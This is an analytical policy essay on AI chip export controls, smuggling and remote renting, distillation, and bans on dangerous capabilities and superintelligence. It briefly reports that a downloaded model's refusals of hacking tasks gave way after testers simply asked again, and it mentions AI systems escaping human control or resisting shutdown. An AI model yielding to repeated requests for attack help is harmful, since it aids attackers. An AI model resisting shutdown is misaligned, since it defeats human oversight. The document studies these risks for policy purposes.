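In this section, prevalence means how many developers can build one of the world's most capable models. One graphics card is enough to run a nudifier at home, but training such a model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The US government has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022, though some companies have got around the restrictions from the start.

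### Why chips are a chokepoint

Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, and AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the others made outside China. Nearly all of these companies rely on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory.

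All of these companies are in the United States or in countries friendly to it. American export law also covers many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so the US government can restrict sales by a Taiwanese factory as well as by an American designer. China has its own chip designers, such as Huawei, but they need factories, chipmaking machines and memory, and the United States and its allies restrict access to all three.

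### The rules since 2022

The first rules limited the performance of chips that companies could sell to China, and Nvidia responded with slightly altered chips that stayed within the limits. Lennart Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, blames errors in the rules for this and writes that these chips enabled the rise of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. The Commerce Department tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the department required a licence for them in April 2025. Washington lifted the restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted imports itself.

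The Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the rules again in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets companies seek licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, on the condition that shipments of a product there do not exceed half of shipments to American customers. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, China has in effect blocked the H200 to push its companies towards domestic chips. As of late 2026, China was mostly refusing the H200, a fairly good chip, and the United States still banned sales of its best ones.

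Until November 2026, the rules covered sending chips to China but generally not renting them to Chinese companies from data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence unless the buyer is American, because US officials think chips sent there are especially likely to end up in China.

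### How many chips did smugglers get through?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, extrapolated from known cases to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Its estimates range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. By these estimates, smuggled chips provided 1% to 40% of the training compute that China acquired that year, with a median of 10%.

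Epoch AI's newer estimate runs to the end of 2025 and uses H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Epoch AI calculates the total in two ways. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing. Epoch AI lowers this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the estimated number of sellers in China by how many chips each sells.

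The first method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing power but only 3% of the world's.

The range is wide largely because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. If those cases are 80% of all smuggling, the total is about 190,000. If they are 25%, which is Epoch AI's median guess, the total is 600,000, and if they are 10%, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling much.

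Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the known volume. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, although the indictment explicitly states only that servers worth $510 million reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under criminal investigation, which imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites.

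The New York Times found that the American arm of Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese company, had supplied at least $5.6 billion of AI technology in under two years, as ETV Bharat's *How Blacklisted Chinese Firm Gained Access To America's Latest AI Chip Tech* (2026) reports. Officials have looked into it, but the status of the inquiry is unclear. A much smaller case ended in guilty pleas, with Hao Global and its founder admitting to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of chips, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*.

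More computing power may have leaked through one failure at TSMC than through all of this smuggling. TSMC made about three million chip components that ended up with Huawei, and Heim estimates that their combined computing power equals that of about one million H100s. A chokepoint makes enforcement easier, but one careless company there can undo years of customs work.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could legally rent many of the best chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, Hindustan Times reports. If so, more than two-fifths of China's supply came from smuggling that the controls failed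 to stop or rentals they didn't cover.

Other estimates of how much computing power China rents differ. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, writes that even a modest share of American cloud computing could already be adding more than 60% to China's AI compute, which would make rented chips over a third of the total. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented chips at about a fifth of China's total, but ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third. Renting matters more for training the most advanced models because the rented chips are in large clusters. ChinaTalk thinks they make up about a third of the compute China can use for this.

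The value of the new rule depends on how much of this renting it stops. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops sets China's frontier compute back slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would therefore gain the United States more than five months in compute, though probably less in capability.

The rule may stop much less than half. It exempts computing used only for recommender systems, such as those that choose which short videos to show. Most of this renting takes place in the Malaysian state of Johor, where the operator of the two largest sites gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the developer of TikTok. If officials interpret the exemption broadly, much of the renting could continue. The rule also does not currently cover data centres in the United States.

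Early signs suggest that the rule has had some effect. Data centres in the region now have spare capacity, and Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, has reportedly delayed releases because it has fewer chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

### How much computing power did the controls deny China?

There seems to be no published estimate of how much computing power China would have had without the controls, but two rough calculations are possible. The first uses prices. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies around 60% more than it would without the controls. On a fixed budget, they can therefore buy about 62.5% (1/1.6) of what they could have bought otherwise, a loss of about 37.5%.

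The second estimate uses spending. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that China's major technology companies would invest about $102 billion in 2026, or 13% of the $764 billion projected for the American ones. But the Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, which puts China at about 6% of the American amount. If China's compute were proportional to its spending, it would have about twice as much.

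The controls therefore seem to have denied China roughly 40% to 50% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. The figure could be higher, since Chinese companies would probably have spent more if they could have bought the best chips. It could also be lower, because the second calculation compares one year's spending with chips that companies bought over several years, and American companies started earlier.

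Perfect enforcement would have denied China more compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China would.

China's computing power has kept growing despite the export controls. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an Institute for Progress estimate of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026, rising to 8.8 million in 2027. That forecast predates the new rule on renting.

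### A large lead in chips, a small lead in models

American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, while the best Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap has varied between four and 14 months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

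Stanford University's 2026 AI Index went further and said the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. It based this on scores from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The top American model scored 1,503 and the top Chinese one 1,464, a difference of 2.7%. On Arena's scale, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Preferences between everyday answers are weak evidence of which model is better at difficult research or hacking, so the estimates in months are more useful here.

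A 16-fold advantage in computing power has thus produced a lead of only about half a year. One reason is that each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress estimates that this advantage would produce a lead of about 13 months, or slightly over three months for each of the four doublings, if Chinese developers didn't copy from American models. It estimates that copying closes about half of that gap.

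If the controls halved China's computing power, they account for one of the four doublings and would have added about three months to the American lead if there were no copying, or less than two months if there were. This estimate assumes that every doubling is worth the same number of months, which may be wrong. But it helps explain how the controls could greatly reduce the supply of chips while having only a modest effect on China's best models.

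Chinese companies can also concentrate the chips they have. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough for one laboratory to match its American rivals. Heim similarly writes that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A country with half as many chips can still train one very good model, but it will have fewer left for experiments and for serving customers.

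### Copying from American models

Most of the copying is distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers. American companies now use over half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, which lets a model experiment until it solves a problem. By distilling the finished model, another developer can give its own model some of the same skills much more cheaply. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

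Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar result, with a gap of 13 to 14 months instead of six to seven. But it counts every advantage of following close behind, including published ideas and efficiency gains that American companies have already proven. If ChinaTalk is right, blocking distillation alone would recover only part of the difference. Chinese companies have also found their own ways to save compute. In testimony to a US congressional committee, Kyle Chan describes new designs from DeepSeek and Moonshot that use much less computing power and memory.

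Distillation weakens chip controls because a company can get some of the benefit of banned chips without having any. The company still needs chips to train and run its own model. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but may not work for long. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could widen to as much as nine months if distillation becomes harder.

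### Fewer frontier developers or a faster rival?

Supporters think the controls have kept China from matching the American frontier. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls them "incredibly successful" and argues that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Some Chinese executives also describe a chip shortage. According to Hindustan Times, Tencent's president told analysts that the company's model training would slow down. This is fairly good evidence, because companies rarely like to give investors bad news.

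Even so, the controls are probably not the main reason there are so few frontier developers. Companies in Britain, France and Japan can buy Nvidia's best chips, yet none of them has built a frontier model since 2023 either. Training one also takes a lot of money and rare expertise.

Within China, the controls seem likely to hurt the smaller developers most. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and make money from other businesses. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and need to keep releasing new models to raise funds. If all four gave up, only three of these seven developers would remain, but the most capable Chinese model might be almost as good as before. This would help reduce dangers that grow with the number of developers but do little about dangers that depend on how capable the best model is.

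Critics think the controls have given China a reason to build a supply chain that Washington can't restrict. Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. The bank UBS expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025.

These are shares of a market that the controls have made smaller, so they can rise without much growth in production. Suppose China buys 40 units of computing power from domestic companies and 60 from abroad. If domestic sales rise to 60 and imports fall to 7, the domestic share reaches about 90%, but total purchases fall by a third.

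China's production of AI chips looks limited so far. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even if it makes far more chips than most people expect. China's main memory maker, CXMT, can use only a fifth of the high-bandwidth memory it produces. However, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* argues that Chinese factories could meet a large domestic demand if they devoted enough of their capacity to AI chips.

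China might have built this supply chain anyway. Its large subsidies for chipmakers began years before the controls, and its refusal of the H200 suggests it would favour domestic chips even if Washington lifted the ban. The critics' argument is also stronger against limits on sales of Nvidia's chips, which give Huawei more customers, than against limits on lithography machines, which make it harder for Huawei's suppliers to make its chips.

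Many participants in this debate have money at stake. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, and called an earlier set of rules "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the controls restrain, and it also supplied the figures on distillation from its own models. SemiAnalysis sells research to the chip industry. The Institute for Progress campaigns for tighter controls, though it doesn't sell chips or models.

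Better evidence should become available over the next two years. If the controls are mainly holding China back, Huawei's production should keep falling relative to Nvidia's, and the gap between the two countries' best models should widen. If they are mainly speeding up the development of a rival supply chain, China's total computing power should recover quickly as domestic chips replace rented and smuggled ones, and a Chinese company should be able to train a near-frontier model entirely on domestic chips.

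A wider gap wouldn't show by itself that the chip controls were working, because American companies strengthened their defences against distillation at about the same time as the new rule on renting. Researchers could compare Chinese developers that lost access to rented chips with those that had stockpiled their own, since the defences affect both groups. The comparison would be imperfect, because the companies with stockpiles are also the richest.

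## How long can a ban keep a fixed capability scarce?

Chip controls limit who can build the most capable models, and the cost of building one rises every year. Many people who want to restrict AI are more worried about a particular skill, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. Once one company has built a model with that skill, others can build a similar one for less and less money. Prevalence here means how many actors can get a model with a given dangerous skill.

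### Two kinds of target

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes frontier targets, which move up with the best model in the world, from fixed-capability targets, which stay the same. She thinks governments have a reasonable chance of controlling the frontier but will lose control of any fixed capability, usually within a few years.

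The gap between the cost of training a frontier model and the cost of matching a fixed capability widens quickly. The cost of training a frontier model is growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Suppose a frontier model costs $100 million today and the cost of matching it falls tenfold every year. At these rates, in three years a new frontier model would cost about $4.3 billion, which very few companies could pay, while a model as good as today's would cost $100,000, which a criminal gang could afford.

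Toner writes that an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming laptop a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

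### How much time a higher price buys

Suppose a capability costs C when it first appears, and the cost of reproducing it falls by a factor r every year. After t years it costs C / r^t. An actor with budget B can afford it after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

years. If enforcement multiplies the cost by m, for example because buyers have to smuggle chips, the wait grows by

ln(m) / ln(r)

years. This extra delay doesn't depend on C or B, so enforcement that raises everyone's costs equally delays a rich government and a poor gang by the same amount.

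The table shows the result for a capability that first costs $100 million and an actor with $1 million.

| Yearly fall in cost (r) | Wait without a ban | Extra wait if enforcement doubles the cost | Extra wait if enforcement raises the cost tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8 months | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 4 months | 1 year |
| 30-fold | 16 months | 2 months | 8 months |

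Real enforcement rarely raises prices tenfold. Illegal handguns in Chicago cost roughly three times as much as legal ones, and a markup of that size would delay buyers by less than six months at r = 10. The 60% increase that the AI Futures Project attributes to American chip controls would delay them by about two and a half months.

A permanent ban is much harder. If the cost of reaching the capability falls by a factor of r each year, enforcement has to multiply that cost by r^n to keep the same actor out for n extra years. For five years, that means a 243-fold increase at r = 3 and a 100,000-fold increase at r = 10.

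### How fast training gets cheaper

The best-known estimate of r, by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. It covers only gains from the main stage of training, not from post-training.

Newer estimates are higher. A LessWrong post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of performance on an index of ten tests, it measured how fast the smallest amount of training compute used to reach that level fell. The median across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. The post's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

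That range is wide because results for individual performance levels varied from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. One unusually efficient or wasteful model can change the trend. A similar calculation by Ho and colleagues in 2025 ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median around 10, but they considered the method unreliable. Critics of the post pointed out that developers increasingly train models to do well on the popular tests, and that recent models often do better by using more computing power on each answer. Both make training look more efficient than it is. But one of these critics made a forecast that implied a 12.7-fold fall over the next year, so the two sides mostly agree that 3-fold is too low.

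These figures are in computing operations, but a budget is in money. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying this by the fall in the compute requirement gives r of about 15 for a 10-fold fall and about 30 for a 20-fold fall. On these estimates, enforcement that made training ten times as expensive would delay the capability by eight to ten months. With the post's full range, the delay would be between five months and two years.

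Enforcement might also reduce r, because part of the fall in cost comes from distillation, and people outside a company can't distil its best model if they can't use it. If that lowered r from 30 to 15, an actor who could spend only a hundredth of the original cost would wait about four months longer, even if the ban didn't raise prices.

The price customers pay to run an already trained model is a separate figure. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a 5- to 10-fold yearly fall. These estimates help predict how often people will use a capability once they have it, but they shouldn't go into the formula for when a new actor can build a model with that capability.

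### When somebody publishes the weights

Most criminals don't have to wait until they can afford to train a model, because they can download one. A dangerous capability stops being scarce when someone releases the first open-weight model that has it.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the latest estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The two indexes measure different skills, so these figures don't show that the lag is growing.

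Other tests give similar results. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the source of the four-to-seven-month lag that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate hacking tasks, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from few simulations, but long attacks are closer to what a criminal would need.

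Open-weight models may also look more capable than they are on tests whose questions are public, since developers can train on those questions. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

Many of the strongest open-weight models are too large for a home computer, but smaller models soon match their capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best models that fit on a consumer graphics card were at most about a year behind the frontier.

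Safeguards in the two downloaded models did little to slow AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but it complied after the testers asked again a few times. The attacks were also cheap to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

An American ban on open-weight releases would probably do little to lengthen this lag, because both models AISI tested are Chinese. China would have to restrict such releases too.

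### Permanent control or a limited delay

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for lasting nonproliferation in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In Toner's summary, their plan against terrorist misuse would have governments track advanced chips, companies guard the weights of dangerous models, and developers build in safeguards that stop models from helping with attacks.

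Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind this plan. She agrees that AI could make terrible attacks much easier, that enough people would try them, that society can't reliably stop them yet, and that one successful attack could kill thousands or millions. But she doesn't conclude that governments should try to keep the capability scarce indefinitely, because she thinks they would fail and damage civil liberties in the process.

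She would treat the period before a capability spreads as an adaptation buffer, during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Against hacking, governments could help power companies and hospitals improve their security and plan how to recover from a large attack. Software companies could build the newest models' capabilities into defensive tools.

Predicting a capability before it appears can also lengthen the buffer. If testers foresee it five months before the first frontier model has it, and an open-weight model follows seven months after that, defenders have a year to prepare. Toner therefore wants AI companies to run more trials of how much their models help people with dangerous tasks.

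Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists who prefer resilience to nonproliferation, describe in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute how controls would become more intrusive. Limits on chips wouldn't be enough, so a government would have to forbid open-weight releases, then limit access to hosted models, and perhaps license every new model or restrict the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance at what point they would stop adding controls.

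The falling cost of training supports this argument. Suppose a law requires a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, because a dangerous skill takes that many to train. If the number of operations needed falls tenfold a year, regulators would have to lower the limit to 10²² within three years to cover the same skill. If ten organisations could afford to train such a model at first, and each tenfold fall in cost multiplies that number by ten, inspectors would then have to watch 10,000 organisations.

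Kapoor and Narayanan also call nonproliferation brittle. A single discovery that made training ten times cheaper would offset a tenfold increase in its price, and society would be unprepared if the government had relied on scarcity.

Their objection is strong against a permanent ban but much weaker against a temporary one. Under the same assumptions, a ban that expired after one year would never require inspectors to watch more than 100 organisations. Legislators could write the expiry date into the law, though they might be tempted to extend the ban if defenders weren't ready.

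Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience has a political weakness. It needs money and cooperation from many agencies, companies and local governments, while a president acting alone can restrict an AI company. They describe the American government's efforts at resilience so far as underwhelming. A critic could reasonably ask why a government too disorganised to improve hospital security should rely on a strategy that requires such improvements.

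*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, develops the same idea more systematically. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a given capability at a given level of spread, and sorts the measures into those that avoid harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For an attack on a power grid, these might be prosecuting hackers, fixing the grid's software and keeping spare transformers. Bernardi and colleagues think that controlling AI development gets harder as the number of developers grows, but they propose adaptation as a complement to such controls.

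These positions are closer than they first appear. Toner supports "limited, targeted nonproliferation efforts" that postpone wide availability, including the usual practice of keeping the newest models private for a while. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access may help in the short run, and think that well-run pre-release testing could give defenders more time. When Toner presses supporters of nonproliferation, many say they want open releases delayed by only a year or two. The two sides disagree mainly about what should happen when the delay ends.

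Toner's argument covers only people misusing AI. She is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because nobody has experience with that problem.

### What the Mythos Preview buffer achieved

Anthropic created an adaptation buffer of this kind on 7 April 2026. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead of releasing the model generally, the company gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also offered them up to $100 million in free use. No law required this, but an access ban that exempted approved users would work in much the same way.

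The length of the buffer depends on who counts as having the capability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced, and AISI names both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, on 9 June, nine weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement. Ordinary users therefore waited weeks for access to the underlying technology, though both public models are hosted and their safeguards still limited what people could do with them.

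The buffer against attackers with their own copy has lasted longer. If open-weight models trail by six to seven months, one as good as Mythos Preview should have appeared between early October and early November 2026. But AISI warned in July that earlier lags don't predict how soon open-weight models will match such a large jump. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. GLM-5.3's score in October suggests that this buffer has lasted at least about six months and may not have ended.

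Defenders found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as in an earlier version with an older model. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations to join, including power, water and healthcare companies.

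Fixing the flaws has been much slower, at least in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. By 2 November, a public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws that the company's models had found in such software. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic and these firms had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 629 (about 12%). Anthropic says that human checking limits the number of reports. Some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly.

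Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 fixes on the same dashboard about two months earlier, so maintainers were fixing roughly 100 flaws a month. At that pace, they would need about three and a half years to fix the remaining 4,458, even if nobody reported another. The pace could improve, since more maintainers are using AI to write fixes, but the buffer would have to last several times longer than the usual open-weight lag.

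Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, also doubts that the flaws are as numerous and serious as Anthropic suggests. Anthropic's detailed ledger then listed only 202 fixes, fewer than half the dashboard's total, and 245 withdrawn reports. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude considered 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complains that Anthropic hasn't published enough detail to check its results.

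Part of this discrepancy comes from how Anthropic defines a valid flaw. It counts any real flaw, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer doesn't plan to fix it. This definition is reasonable for measuring the model's accuracy, but it overstates how much work defenders have left, and therefore how badly the buffer fell short.

The dashboard also leaves out most of the flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own products. Companies can fix these faster because they don't have to persuade a volunteer. Customers of Anthropic's security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, using a model that was already public. This helps companies that can pay for security staff, but it suggests that defenders could have done some of the work without special access to Mythos Preview.

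A fix protects users only after they install it, and until then it can help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for six versions of Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 per version. An attacker with an open-weight model can therefore wait for a defender to find the flaw. Faster updates would reduce this danger, and they don't depend on keeping any AI model scarce.

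### A government order to withdraw a model

The American government tried a much more forceful restriction in June. Three days after Fable 5's release, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a more capable version, for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company couldn't comply without disabling both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way of getting around the safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

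The government lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that users got the model back the next day.

The order shows that a government can make a hosted model unavailable within hours, which would be impossible with GLM-5.3. It probably didn't make hacking skills much scarcer. Anthropic said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same simple flaws, though the company had a commercial interest in saying so. The episode also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about intrusive control. By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no specific reasons, and it took a product away from customers who had done nothing wrong. The security commitments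 may be the more lasting benefit if they make the safeguards harder to get around.

### Why biology may be different

A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in an afternoon, but a country may need years to prepare for an engineered pandemic. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Governments could probably start screening and stockpiling within a seven-month buffer, but the vaccines would take much longer.

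An attacker with a capable model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan want to put controls there, because they work whether the attacker got help from an AI model or a textbook. Physical supplies also don't get cheaper as fast as AI does. Suppose a biological attack would take $10 million worth of AI and $200,000 worth of laboratory supplies. If the AI gets ten times cheaper every year, it costs $10,000 after three years. Doubling its price would then add $10,000 to the cost of an attack, while doubling the price of the supplies would add $200,000. This advantage would shrink if AI could also replace practical skill, for example by guiding a beginner through each step of the lab work.

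Governments have also had more warning about biology. In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner considered this forecast clear enough to start the adaptation buffer, so the buffer began more than a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

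## Would a ban on superintelligence that leaks still reduce the risk?

Toner's adaptation buffer may not help against AI systems that escape human control. A ban on superintelligence would have to last until researchers solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Prevalence here means how many projects could build a superintelligence and, most importantly, how soon the first would succeed. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, disaster would follow if even one project built a superintelligence in violation of the ban. A leaky ban could still help by making this less likely, or by delaying it until somebody knows how to build one safely.

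### The American bill

On 23 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Congressman Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system counts if it matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. An AI that was only as good as people at most tasks would meet the first definition, so the ban would cover systems well below what most people mean by superintelligence.

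The summary gives no compute threshold, so regulators would have to judge what a system can do, which is hard to test in advance. That difficulty would matter less at first, because the bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The agency would monitor frontier models throughout their lifecycle, supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

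People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them. The chance of punishment would probably be high, since only a few American companies could build such a system and officials know where their offices and data centres are. Some of their employees might also report a violation. The Los Angeles Times quotes a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who support the bill. The engineer considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

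When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight of AI.

Even if the bill passed and every American company obeyed it, development could continue abroad. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up with the frontier. They think a US–China agreement without global enforcement would last until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years. Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence projects elsewhere. Sanders compares this to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev.

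### A treaty that counts chips

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shows what an international ban might involve. The United States and China would lead it, each with a veto, and try to bring in every other country. The treaty would forbid anyone to train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Owners could keep running existing models, but could not modify them with more than 10²³ operations of further training.

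Members would enforce these limits by moving every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because only a few companies make them.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The times for larger hidden clusters are based on the same assumptions, and the last column summarises how easily they think authorities could find a cluster of each size.

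| H100s in a hidden cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Low |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Unclear |
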